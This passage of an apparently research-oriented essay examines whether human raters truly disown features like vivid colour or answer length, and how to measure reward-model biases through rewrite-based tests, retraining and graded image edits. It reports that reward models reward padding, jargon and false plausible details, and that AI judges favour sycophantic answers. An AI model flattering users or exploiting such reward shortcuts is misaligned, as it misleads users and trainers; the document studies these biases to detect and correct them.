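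A rater with perfect attention and a thorough knowledge of photography still would not know how much vividness to trade for how much naturalness. That is a reason to doubt that she has a similar inner agent, a discerning judge whom bright colours distract. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But a customer can check that mistake against a price list, while a rater has no equivalent for photographs.

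The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, replied that purification needs no inner agent. If someone cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that he would rather eat fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden responded in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) with the example of Joe, who looks in a mirror and regrets eating cake. Had Joe arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which setting shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is. Likewise, a rater may be thinking about what good photographs have in common when filling in a questionnaire, but is thinking about the particular pictures when comparing two sunsets.

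This criticism is weaker against disowned features than against economists' reconstructions, because the rater states her standard herself and nobody has to infer it. It is still a reason not to assume that the standard is her true preference.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes a definition of purified preferences that doesn't assume an inner agent. A person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of them whose attitudes are all consistent, but who otherwise differs from them as little as possible. Suppose a rater also complains about garish advertisements and regrets buying an over-bright print. Dropping her standard would mean changing those attitudes too, so the closest consistent version of her keeps the standard and votes differently. For a rater with no such related views, the version who drops the standard and the version who votes differently may be equally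 close, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use.

### Disowning vivid colour as a show of good taste

Raters may also say that saturation should not count because people with good taste are supposed to say so. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that people use taste to mark their social position, partly by rejecting pleasures that seem too easy. Strong colour is an obvious candidate for rejection.

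A rater who learned a standard from others may still sincerely hold it, since people learn most of their standards that way. Raters can also vote to make a good impression, for instance when they know that an employer checks their votes.

Researchers can test whether a rater disowns vivid colour only for show by attaching a consequence to her statement. They could promise each rater a print and let her either pick it herself or have it picked by a rule that ignores saturation. A rater who disowns vivid colour only for show has a reason to pick the print herself. Doing so is weak evidence of insincerity, though, because people generally dislike having choices made for them. Letting the rule pick is better evidence that she means what she said.

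### Letting people revise the choice or the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used an incentive of this kind to find out whether people regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants considered 18 rules and decided, for each, whether they wanted it to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Six were standard axioms of decision theory, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C". Six were control rules that reversed the axioms ("choose C over A"), and six were meaningless distractors.
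2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the axioms in them.
3. A screen showed each rule they had selected beside any choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation of the conflict. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Any decision, original or revised, could determine what a participant was paid.

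On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom and about 10% each control rule. Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who selected one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not (p = 0.131). When the screen showed them the conflicts, they responded as follows:

| | Left both as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other changes |
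|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Control rules (124 conflicts) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people themselves regard as mistakes. This figure seems too high, since participants also changed 20% of the choices that conflicted with control rules, which were designed to be unappealing. Some people evidently adjust their choices to whatever rule is on the screen. The 37% may partly reflect fatigue. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

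The averages also hide large differences between axioms. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that, when revising their choices, participants favoured only two of the six axioms over their controls. One was the rule about A, B and C. Under the other, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. Bayle and colleagues then tested this second axiom online with 451 people. Participants who had selected the axiom and broken it changed an average of 21% of the choices that broke it, compared with 7% for its control.

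In the same replication, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. A rater's agreement that saturation should not count is similarly weak evidence if she would also have agreed that it should count.

Savage's change of mind may not be typical either. His original preferences broke an axiom called independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, participants changed 31% of the choices that conflicted with independence and 31% of those that conflicted with its reverse.

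Raters asked to reconsider a matter of taste may be even less inclined to change their votes, because there is no argument like Savage's table to show them that vivid colour is irrelevant. Only an experiment with raters can settle whether they are less inclined.

### Reasons to distrust reflection

People who have just examined their preferences may be worse judges than people who haven't. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons leads people to notice, and then base their choices on, criteria that are not the best. The result counts against reflection only if the experts are a suitable standard, which is open to doubt for jam and more so for pictures.

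Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's later satisfaction to judge their choices, so they didn't need experts. Participants chose a poster to take home. Those who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster from those who hadn't, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the original feelings gradually return. If so, a rater who rejects vivid pictures just after discussing saturation may like them again within a month.

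Choice blindness creates the opposite problem. In the original 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly swapped some of the photographs before asking for reasons. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In a 2014 follow-up, people became more likely to choose the face they wrongly believed they had picked.

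A rater who learns that she favours saturated pictures may start to defend that preference, even if the pattern arose by chance, which can easily happen with only 20 matched pairs. Her stated standard can look firmer than it is once she has analysed her reasons, and so can the preference shown in her votes once she has seen a record of them.

### What editing inferred preferences can show

The experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, in which people corrected a model's guesses about their taste in films and moral actions, do not provide direct evidence on this question. Participants never saw a conflict between a standard and their choices, and they had no opportunity to revise a choice. Their method does show how a developer could compromise between the two. It estimates a person's weights $\theta$ by minimising

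$$L_{\text{choices}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the person's choices, and the second keeps the weights small. In the third, $\bar\theta$ stands for the weights implied by the person's corrections, and $\mu$ sets how much those corrections count. When $\mu = 0$, the corrections have no effect on the estimate, and as $\mu$ grows, the estimate approaches $\bar\theta$.

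For moral dilemmas, values of $\mu$ between 0.01 and 1 usually predicted best, whereas the live experiment had used 2. The corrections helped less as the model saw more choices. These results are useful for prediction, but they don't show a developer whether the rater's statement or choice should prevail. Success was measured by how well the model predicted further choices, so a standard that people hold but fail to follow would count as an error.

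### A re-rating protocol

Researchers can adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to preference data. Besides saturation, the procedure needs a comparison feature that raters accept as a reason, such as sharpness.

1. Raters vote on ordinary pairs, with matched pairs for saturation and for sharpness mixed in.
2. After the voting, they say which features should count for this kind of request. The list includes a reversed rule, "the more saturated picture should win", to catch people who agree with everything.
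3. About a week later, a random half of the raters see a summary of their own votes on both features. The other half see the same pairs again without a summary.
4. Raters who saw the summary answer two questions, neither with a preselected answer: whether to keep, change or drop the standard, and whether to keep or change the votes.
5. About three weeks after that, everyone votes on new pairs, with no reminder of the summary or the standard.

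The summary should avoid words such as "mistake", "bias" and "inconsistent". It might read: "In 20 pairs that differed mainly in saturation, you chose the more saturated picture 14 times. You also said that saturation should not count in this kind of comparison. You can change your votes, your statement, both or neither."

Random assignment matters because researchers will be tempted to study only raters with striking patterns. Suppose every rater has a 56% chance of choosing the more saturated picture in any pair. Those who chose it at least 14 times out of 20 will drop to about 56% on new pairs, even if they don't reflect on their choices. Raters who saw no summary will drop just as far, so comparing the two groups removes this effect.

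Sharpness serves a different purpose. If raters who saw the summary also become less likely to choose sharper pictures, the summary has probably made them self-conscious about any pattern. Let $S$ be the share of votes for the more saturated picture in the final step, and $C$ the share for the sharper one. The change due to the standard is then roughly

$$E = (S_{\text{summary}} - S_{\text{none}}) - (C_{\text{summary}} - C_{\text{none}}).$$

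For example, the share for saturation might be 53% with the summary and 60% without it, and the share for sharpness 58% with the summary and 60% without it. Then $E = -7 - (-2) = -5$ percentage points. Detecting a change of this size with 80% power takes about 3,100 independent votes for each of the four shares.

The delay before the final vote shows whether a revision lasts. Combined with what raters said in step 4, it leads to different conclusions about the exploit:

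| What raters do | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Keep the standard, change their votes, and still vote differently weeks later | They regard the earlier votes as lapses, which supports the exploit reading |
| Keep the standard and change their votes, but return to the old pattern | The evidence is mixed: they may keep lapsing, or the revision may have been a passing effect of reflection |
| Drop the standard and keep their votes | They no longer disown the feature, so the exploit reading fails for them |
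| Narrow the standard, for example to news photographs | The exploit reading can hold only for the kinds of request that remain |
| Leave both as they were | They have not said which should prevail, and fatigue is a possible cause |
| Change their votes on sharpness just as much | The summary probably caused the change, so it says little about the standard |

Researchers should report the unresolved cases separately. If raters split as people did in the conflicts over axioms, 47% would change their votes, 13% would drop the standard and 37% would leave both alone. Those 37% might or might not regard their votes as lapses, so the share of raters who do could be anywhere from 47% to 84%. This range doesn't account for people who change their votes merely because a rule is on the screen.

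A developer may still reduce the influence of saturation on the reward for the unresolved raters. Infante and colleagues call this kind of adjustment regularisation, which means making untidy preferences fit a model without claiming to have found what people really want. The developer has then chosen the standard and cannot cite these raters as evidence that the gain was an exploit.

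## Testing text reward models by changing one feature at a time

The earlier steps estimate the weight that raters say a feature should have ($s$) and the weight it has in their votes ($h$). This step estimates $m$, the feature's weight in the reward model's scores. A reward model can score thousands of answers in minutes, without the risk that a human rater will guess the purpose of the test, so researchers can collect as many scores as they like. The hard part is producing two answers that differ only in the feature.

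### Why correlation misleads

The easiest method is to split an existing collection into long and short answers and compare their average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this the naive estimate in *RATE*. It has the same flaw as a regression on votes, because long answers also differ from short ones in other ways. For example, if the negative film reviews in a collection contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will seem to favour positive reviews.

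The measured length bias of FsfairX, an open reward model built on Meta's Llama 3, depends heavily on the test method. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested it on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. It picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 77.9% of the time when it was shorter. The gap suggests a strong bias towards length, but it could also arise because pairs with a shorter right answer are harder, for instance because the wrong answer is a detailed and fluent mistake. When Reber and colleagues changed the length of answers directly, they found a much smaller effect on FsfairX's scores than the naive estimate suggested. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations.

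### Rewriting an answer twice

What researchers want to know is the average treatment effect, the change in score when an answer gains the feature and stays the same in every other respect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here $y(1)$ is the answer with the feature and $y(0)$ is the same answer without it. Each real answer is only one of the two, so a language model has to write the other. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else."

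Language models don't follow the second half of that instruction. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos whatever it is asked to change. To show the consequences, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and scrambled some of the spelling in reviews that did:

| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | −7.6 |
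| Rewritten to start with a consonant | "Great to see some of" | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | "It was great to see some of" | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in both.

This second comparison is the RATE method (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for an answer rewritten to have the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one rewritten to lack it. Each answer contributes a difference:

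$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the feature} \\ r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

The average of these differences is the estimate. The original answer's score does not appear in it.

The correction can be large for length too. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a collection of online explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. One of them, a short, uncapitalised comment on the history of shooter games, scored 0.117. The lengthened version scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147. Length seems to add 0.038 to the score when the baseline is the original, but only 0.007 when it is the second rewrite. Across the eight answers, the longer version scores higher every time in comparisons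 with the original, by 0.019 on average. In the RATE comparisons it scores higher five times out of eight, and the average difference across all eight is 0.002 in its favour. Eight answers are too few to estimate how much ArmoRM rewards length, but they show how much the result depends on the baseline.

Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's. In the experiment with vowels, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

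Rewrites that change length can break the first condition, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel. RATE removes the effect of the rewriter's general habits, but not the effect of facts added or cut along with length.

### Five features judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build the matched pairs for their five features. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. The two rewrites formed the pair. For length, list formatting and jargon, the questions were 100 single sentences from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they were 100 generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they were 100 questions about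 language-processing research, 78 of them written by people.

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and Britain for each feature except vagueness. Each participant judged at most three pairs, could answer "Tie" and had to justify every choice. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

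The paper reports two measures. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair $i$, and let $H_i$ be 1 if the human majority chose the version with more of it and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0), \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbb{1}(\Delta_i > 0) - H_i\big|.$$

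Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them. Suppose that, out of four pairs, most people choose the longer answer in pairs 1 and 2, and the reward model chooses it in pairs 3 and 4. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%.

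Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preferences, and averaged the results:

| Feature | Human skew | Reward model skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | substantial |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | well below the models' | about 61% | over 50% |
| List formatting | about the same as the models' | 89.5% | 12.6% |
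| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly below the human figure | 40.6% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon, the most striking case, a model that chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time regardless of people's choices would disagree with them in about 49% of pairs. The reward models disagreed slightly more often, so their scores on these pairs did not predict where people thought jargon was acceptable.

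Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs. These models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did, and they differed most from people on length and vagueness. An AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for human raters in testing whether people reward flattery or padding.

### Why reward models can favour padding when people reject it

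People chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs on which they reached a majority, or 33.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 44%, so people in this experiment leaned clearly against the longer answers.

This is hard to reconcile with the votes on Chatbot Arena, where longer answers tend to win, unless voters like long answers mostly for the information in them. Length without that information may put people off. If so, the reward model is at fault, not the raters, because it has learned to reward length for its own sake from people who don't value length that way.

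A reward model can do this even if it fits the votes as well as possible. Suppose raters give information a weight of $\delta$ and length a weight of zero, and that an answer one standard deviation longer contains $\kappa$ standard deviations more information. The reward model can measure length exactly, but it judges information with an error of variance $v$. The best linear prediction of the votes then gives length a weight of

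$$m = \delta\,\frac{v\kappa}{1 + v - \kappa^2}.$$

With $\delta = \kappa = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, this is about 0.14, enough for the longer of two equally informative answers to win 54% of comparisons. The weight falls to zero only if the reward model judges information perfectly. Length is a useful clue to quality in ordinary answers, but the reward model still uses it when someone has padded an answer.

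The training data fit this account. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer used list formatting, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The data therefore lean slightly toward jargon, but people rejected the jargon-heavy version in about four fifths of the matched pairs. Jargon in ordinary answers probably accompanies expertise, which raters want.

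Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give more direct evidence that reward models learn shortcuts. They trained copies of a small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM and another 25 of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from the other five, so they could compare copies that had seen it with copies that hadn't. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward models' performance was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular language models, and did badly when a rater preferred an answer from an unpopular one.

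However, the human judgments in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison have weaknesses. Only 14 of the 89 majorities on length were unanimous, about the share expected if people had picked at random among the two answers and "Tie". The overall preference is clear, but the verdict on any one pair is noisy, and that noise must explain some of the miscalibration. The participants were also not the people whose preferences trained the reward models. Having to justify each choice may have made them more critical of padding than people who vote casually.

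The longer versions may also have been worse in ways unrelated to length. The paper's example of padding, the answer about exercise, is full of jargon. People disliked jargon even more than length, so they may have rejected some of the longer answers because of jargon.

### Retraining on counterfactual examples

If reward models favour padding because it goes with quality in their training data, training them on pairs that break this association should reduce the bias. To make such pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. The padded answer was therefore always the rejected one in these pairs. They used between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature, and mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs for list formatting and jargon.

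| Feature | Change in skew (percentage points, 95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (percentage points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

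After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The intervals are probably too wide because they were calculated as if the results before and after retraining were separate samples, although both come from the same pairs.

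Retraining brought the skew for length much closer to the human figure but did not reliably improve agreement on individual pairs. The reward models seem to have learned to reward length less in general, without learning when people object to it. Retraining against lists may have made agreement worse, since people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. A developer who corrects a feature before checking that raters disown it can train against the raters' taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias also risks strengthening another, which a later step covers.

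### Newer reward models

By 2026, some reward models had the opposite problem with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, on school mathematics questions. Each question had a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words on average). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

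| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers. The other four models were less likely to identify a correct solution when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length.

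Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbose mathematics, but its scores on the varied answers in RewardBench 2 rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.267), so the penalty would not have been visible from that correlation alone. The model may treat length differently in different subjects, or the longer answers in RewardBench 2 may be better.

Fein and colleagues also tried changing the reward model instead of the text. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation $a$:

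$$a' = a - (p^\top a)\,p$$

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this raised the verbose figure from 56.2% to 75.5% and left the concise one almost unchanged. For DeBERTa, it lowered the verbose figure to 46.6%, which shows that its success had come mostly from length. The same treatment did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the reward models less likely to favor responses that agreed with users who were right.

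Hedging was a cleaner test because it didn't require a rewriter. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. Adding the hedge before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. This penalty may partly come from raters, who also voted against answers that expressed uncertainty in the HH-RLHF dataset. Researchers could test stock phrases in the same way, or use reward models to score the pairs of abstracts from the experiments on overused words.

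These tests start from features that researchers already suspect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose features instead, then kept those that raised the reward but made an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer. They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. On questions about political opinions, triple spaces between words raised the score by 0.41 logits in the final round of the search, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. On questions about invented events, false but plausible details raised the score by 2.52 logits, equivalent to the reward model preferring those answers in about 93% of comparisons. The judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

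Few people would defend triple spacing as a matter of taste, so a human panel would probably agree with the judge about it. Human judgements would still be necessary for flattery or length. The search is also incomplete, since it found candidates in only 7 of 20 topics.

Guesses about why a reward model gave an answer a high score are often wrong. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o read pairs of answers and suggested why a reward model had scored one higher. The researchers then added the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved in the expected direction for only 35% to 38% of the suggestions, depending on the reward model. Explainers trained on the results of such edits did better, but the best of them reached only 41% to 48%. Someone who reads a few high-scoring answers and concludes that polish raised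 their scores is making the same kind of guess.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested reward models and AI judges for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong ones were still highly susceptible to several. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrected five reward models without retraining them, and the most effective corrections differed between models and datasets. A result for one reward model is therefore weak evidence about another, especially the private ones leading companies use.

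### How the test can go wrong

The most common problem is that the rewrite adds content. Fein and colleagues told their rewriter to "Add more explanation" and include additional context, so their verbose solutions contained more than padding. That instruction suits their question of whether length can outweigh correctness, but it can't show how a reward model scores words that add nothing. To isolate padding, researchers can have a language model list the distinct claims in both versions and discard any pair whose lists differ. If the reward model no longer prefers the longer version in the remaining pairs, its earlier preference was for the added information.

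The rewriter's own style can also affect the score. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each text was of each of ten language models and found that all five reward models favoured some styles over others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but some were as large as 0.2 to 0.4. RATE corrects for this if both rewrites carry the style equally. Wang and colleagues also checked for it by using rewriters from three companies and looking for effects that appeared with all of them. Another check is a placebo edit, such as paraphrasing an answer without changing its length. If this moves the score as much as padding the answer does, the experiment has not shown an effect of padding.

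Some features make no sense for some answers. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not add negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes without writing that the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Any fall in the score might reflect the odd wording rather than the sentiment. Researchers have to read a sample of the rewrites to catch such cases.

An effect can look smaller than it is when scores are near the top or bottom of their range. Suppose a reward model applies the logistic function to an internal score to produce a score between 0 and 1, and padding adds 0.5 to the internal score. An average answer's reported score rises from 0.50 to 0.62, but an excellent answer's rises only from 0.95 to 0.97. A test using only excellent answers would make the effect look about six times smaller. Measuring the change in the internal score avoids this, as does testing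 answers of varied quality.

Skew has a different weakness because it ignores the size of the difference in score. A reward model that always scores the longer version 0.01 logits higher has a skew of 100%, although that lead corresponds to winning only 50.2% of comparisons. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference in score. It is even better to plot a dose-response curve, using versions that are, for example, 10%, 50% and 200% longer than the original. A reward model might give a slightly elaborated version a higher score than the original and a version three times as long a lower one, and a test at one length would show only one of these effects.

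Finally, a reader may want the longer version. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists when users asked how to do an everyday task, but not across a broad mixture of requests. People following instructions may well prefer a list too. Corrections that ignore the request can introduce errors. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from FsfairX's score for every character in an answer, its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.6% on pairs in which the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 82.4% on pairs in which the better answer had the more elaborate style.

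Researchers should therefore estimate $m$ separately for each kind of request, and show the same pairs to raters from the group whose votes trained the reward model. When someone asks for a full explanation, if the reward model scores the longer version higher and those raters also prefer it, the model is reproducing their taste for that kind of request. When someone asks for a quick tip, if the raters reject the longer version but the reward model still scores it higher, the difference is a model gap.

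## Testing image reward models for saturation, contrast and gloss

Researchers can test image reward models for saturation and contrast more cleanly than they can test text reward models for length. Simple arithmetic on pixels can make an image more saturated without moving any of the objects in it, whereas a language model that lengthens an answer tends to change other things too. Gloss is harder to test, because it depends on how light falls on surfaces.

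### Editing one picture in graded steps

The procedure below adapts one that Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used to study skin lightness.

1. Collect pictures for one kind of request, some of them photographs and some generated.
2. Make seven versions of each picture: three with less of the feature, three with more, and one that passes through the same software with the feature unchanged.
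3. Score every version with the same caption.
4. Subtract the unchanged version's score from the others.
5. Repeat with a placebo edit of the same size.
6. Record the edit's side effects, such as lost detail.
7. Show the same versions to raters, since the scores alone give $m$ but not $h$.

The edits are easiest to define in CIELAB, a colour system that gives each pixel a lightness $L^*$ from 0 to 100, a position $a^*$ between green and red, and a position $b^*$ between blue and yellow. For saturation, multiply both colour values by $k$ and leave lightness alone:

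$$(L^*, a^*, b^*) \;\to\; (L^*,\; k a^*,\; k b^*)$$

At $k = 0$ the picture is grey, at 1 it is unchanged, and at 1.3 its colours are 30% stronger. For contrast, stretch lightness around the picture's average $\bar L$ by a factor $c$ and leave colour alone:

$$(L^*, a^*, b^*) \;\to\; \big(\bar L + c\,(L^* - \bar L),\; a^*,\; b^*\big)$$

Even this contrast edit adds a little saturation, because a shadow that gets darker but keeps its colour values looks more richly coloured. Measuring saturation after the edit shows how much was added.

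A good placebo moves pixels as far as the real edit but leaves the feature as it was. Rotating every hue by an angle $\theta$ does this for saturation. A pixel at distance $C$ from grey moves by $|k-1|\,C$ when its colour is strengthened and by $2C\sin(\theta/2)$ when its hue is rotated, so the two edits are the same size when

$$\theta = 2\arcsin\frac{|k-1|}{2}.$$

For $k = 1.3$, the hue rotation is about 17 degrees. For contrast, the placebo can be a uniform shift in lightness of $|c-1|$ times the standard deviation of $L^*$. Neither placebo is perfect. Rotated hues, for example, can make a face look ill. Adding a second placebo, such as a slight crop, helps to show whether the result depends on the choice of placebo.

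The main side effect of stronger colour is clipping, the loss of detail where colours go beyond what a screen can display. Researchers should record the share of clipped pixels in every version. Xu includes this share in a regression:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{feature} + \gamma \cdot \text{clipping}$$

Xu's lightness shifts were too small to clip any pixels. In a saturation test, clipping will increase with the dose, and the regression can separate their effects only if some pictures clip sooner than others. It is safer to start with softly coloured pictures and report the doses at which almost nothing clips.

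Most image reward models score a picture together with its prompt, so the choice of prompt matters too. Xu used "a photo" throughout, which keeps the prompt from affecting the comparison. But raters disown saturation only for certain requests, so the test also needs real prompts.

### Reading the curve

Let $\Delta(k)$ be the average change in score when saturation is multiplied by $k$. For a pair of edits of equal size $d$ in opposite directions, two numbers summarise the curve:

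$$P = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta(1+d) + \Delta(1-d)\big], \qquad T = \Delta(1+d) - \Delta(1-d)$$

$P$ is the average penalty for editing in either direction, and $T$ is the advantage of the more saturated version over the less saturated one. Suppose that strengthening the colours by 30% lowers the score by 0.05 logits, and weakening them by 30% lowers it by 0.35. The reward model is then biased towards saturation, even though the original scores highest. $P$ is 0.20 and $T$ is 0.30, so the more saturated version beats the less saturated one in about 57% of comparisons. If the placebo edit also lowers the score by 0.20, editing itself may account for all of $P$. A generator that produced vivid pictures without traces of editing would then earn a higher reward.

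$T$ is the more useful number here because it leaves out the unedited original, which is also why RATE compares two rewrites. Clipping can still distort $T$, because strengthening colour clips more pixels than weakening it does.

Results from different reward models need a common scale. PickScore's scores, typically about 22, are already close to logits. HPSv2's scores are typically about 0.28 and have to be multiplied by roughly 100, which some papers do before reporting them. Without this rescaling, a sizeable effect on HPSv2 scores can look negligible.

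About 60 pictures are enough to detect an average saturation effect of 0.05 logits with 80% power, if the effect varies between pictures as much as it did for an edit Xu tested on PickScore. The confidence interval for that result implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 logits. Detecting the same preference in human raters would take about 12,500 independent votes.

### Saturation and guidance scale

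The most direct published evidence on saturation comes from *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of a setting that users of image generators can change. Diffusion models, the generators tested in it, start from random noise and remove a little at each step. At every step, the model makes one estimate of the noise with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$. Classifier-free guidance combines them:

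$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

$\omega$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the generator ignores the prompt, at 1 it uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Higher values usually make a picture match its prompt more closely, but they also oversaturate colours and eventually cause visible faults.

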